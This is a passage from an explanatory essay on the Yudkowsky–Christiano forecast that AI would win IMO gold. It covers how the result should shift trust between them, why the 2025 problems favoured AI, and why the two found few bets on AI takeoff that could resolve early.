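Yudkowsky's forecast scored better than Christiano's, with a Brier score of about 0.71 against 0.85, but both men had thought gold unlikely. Because Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust him about twice as much as Christiano on similar questions. If AI had failed to win gold, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92 / 0.84).

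The contest was also unusually favorable to AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings from an American team coach, who rated five of the 2025 problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. An earlier Google system had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, so systems of the same ability could have won only silver on a slightly harder set.

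Christiano had said in advance that an AI win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said the changes would be smaller if AI won in only some years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened.

Other forecasters had been further off, with a median predicted date for an AI gold medal of 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. These errors are limited evidence against late AGI dates, because the gold medal is a famous success and progress on other tasks can be slower than forecast. The 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well as people within five and a half years, but by Levermore's count it still couldn't in early 2023.

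### Why there were so few bets

One result like this can't settle the takeoff dispute. If Yudkowsky's 16% were exactly right, the two men would need, on average, nearly 70 separate bets with the same odds before the results favoured him by ten to one.

Christiano looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but wrote that the two of them found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky expects the world to look fairly ordinary until shortly before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano expects visible economic change first, but not necessarily soon, so an ordinary year fits both views. Christiano was also far from certain of his view and gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance.

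Yudkowsky named things that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and $10 trillion being spent on training one model. Christiano didn't expect those salaries, and he expected that level of spending only after the greatest danger had passed.

The third was the one Christiano and Yudkowsky really disagreed about, whether the world economy would double over four years before the world ended. Christiano offered a bet on a milder version. He gave a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. He could collect if that happened, but he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.
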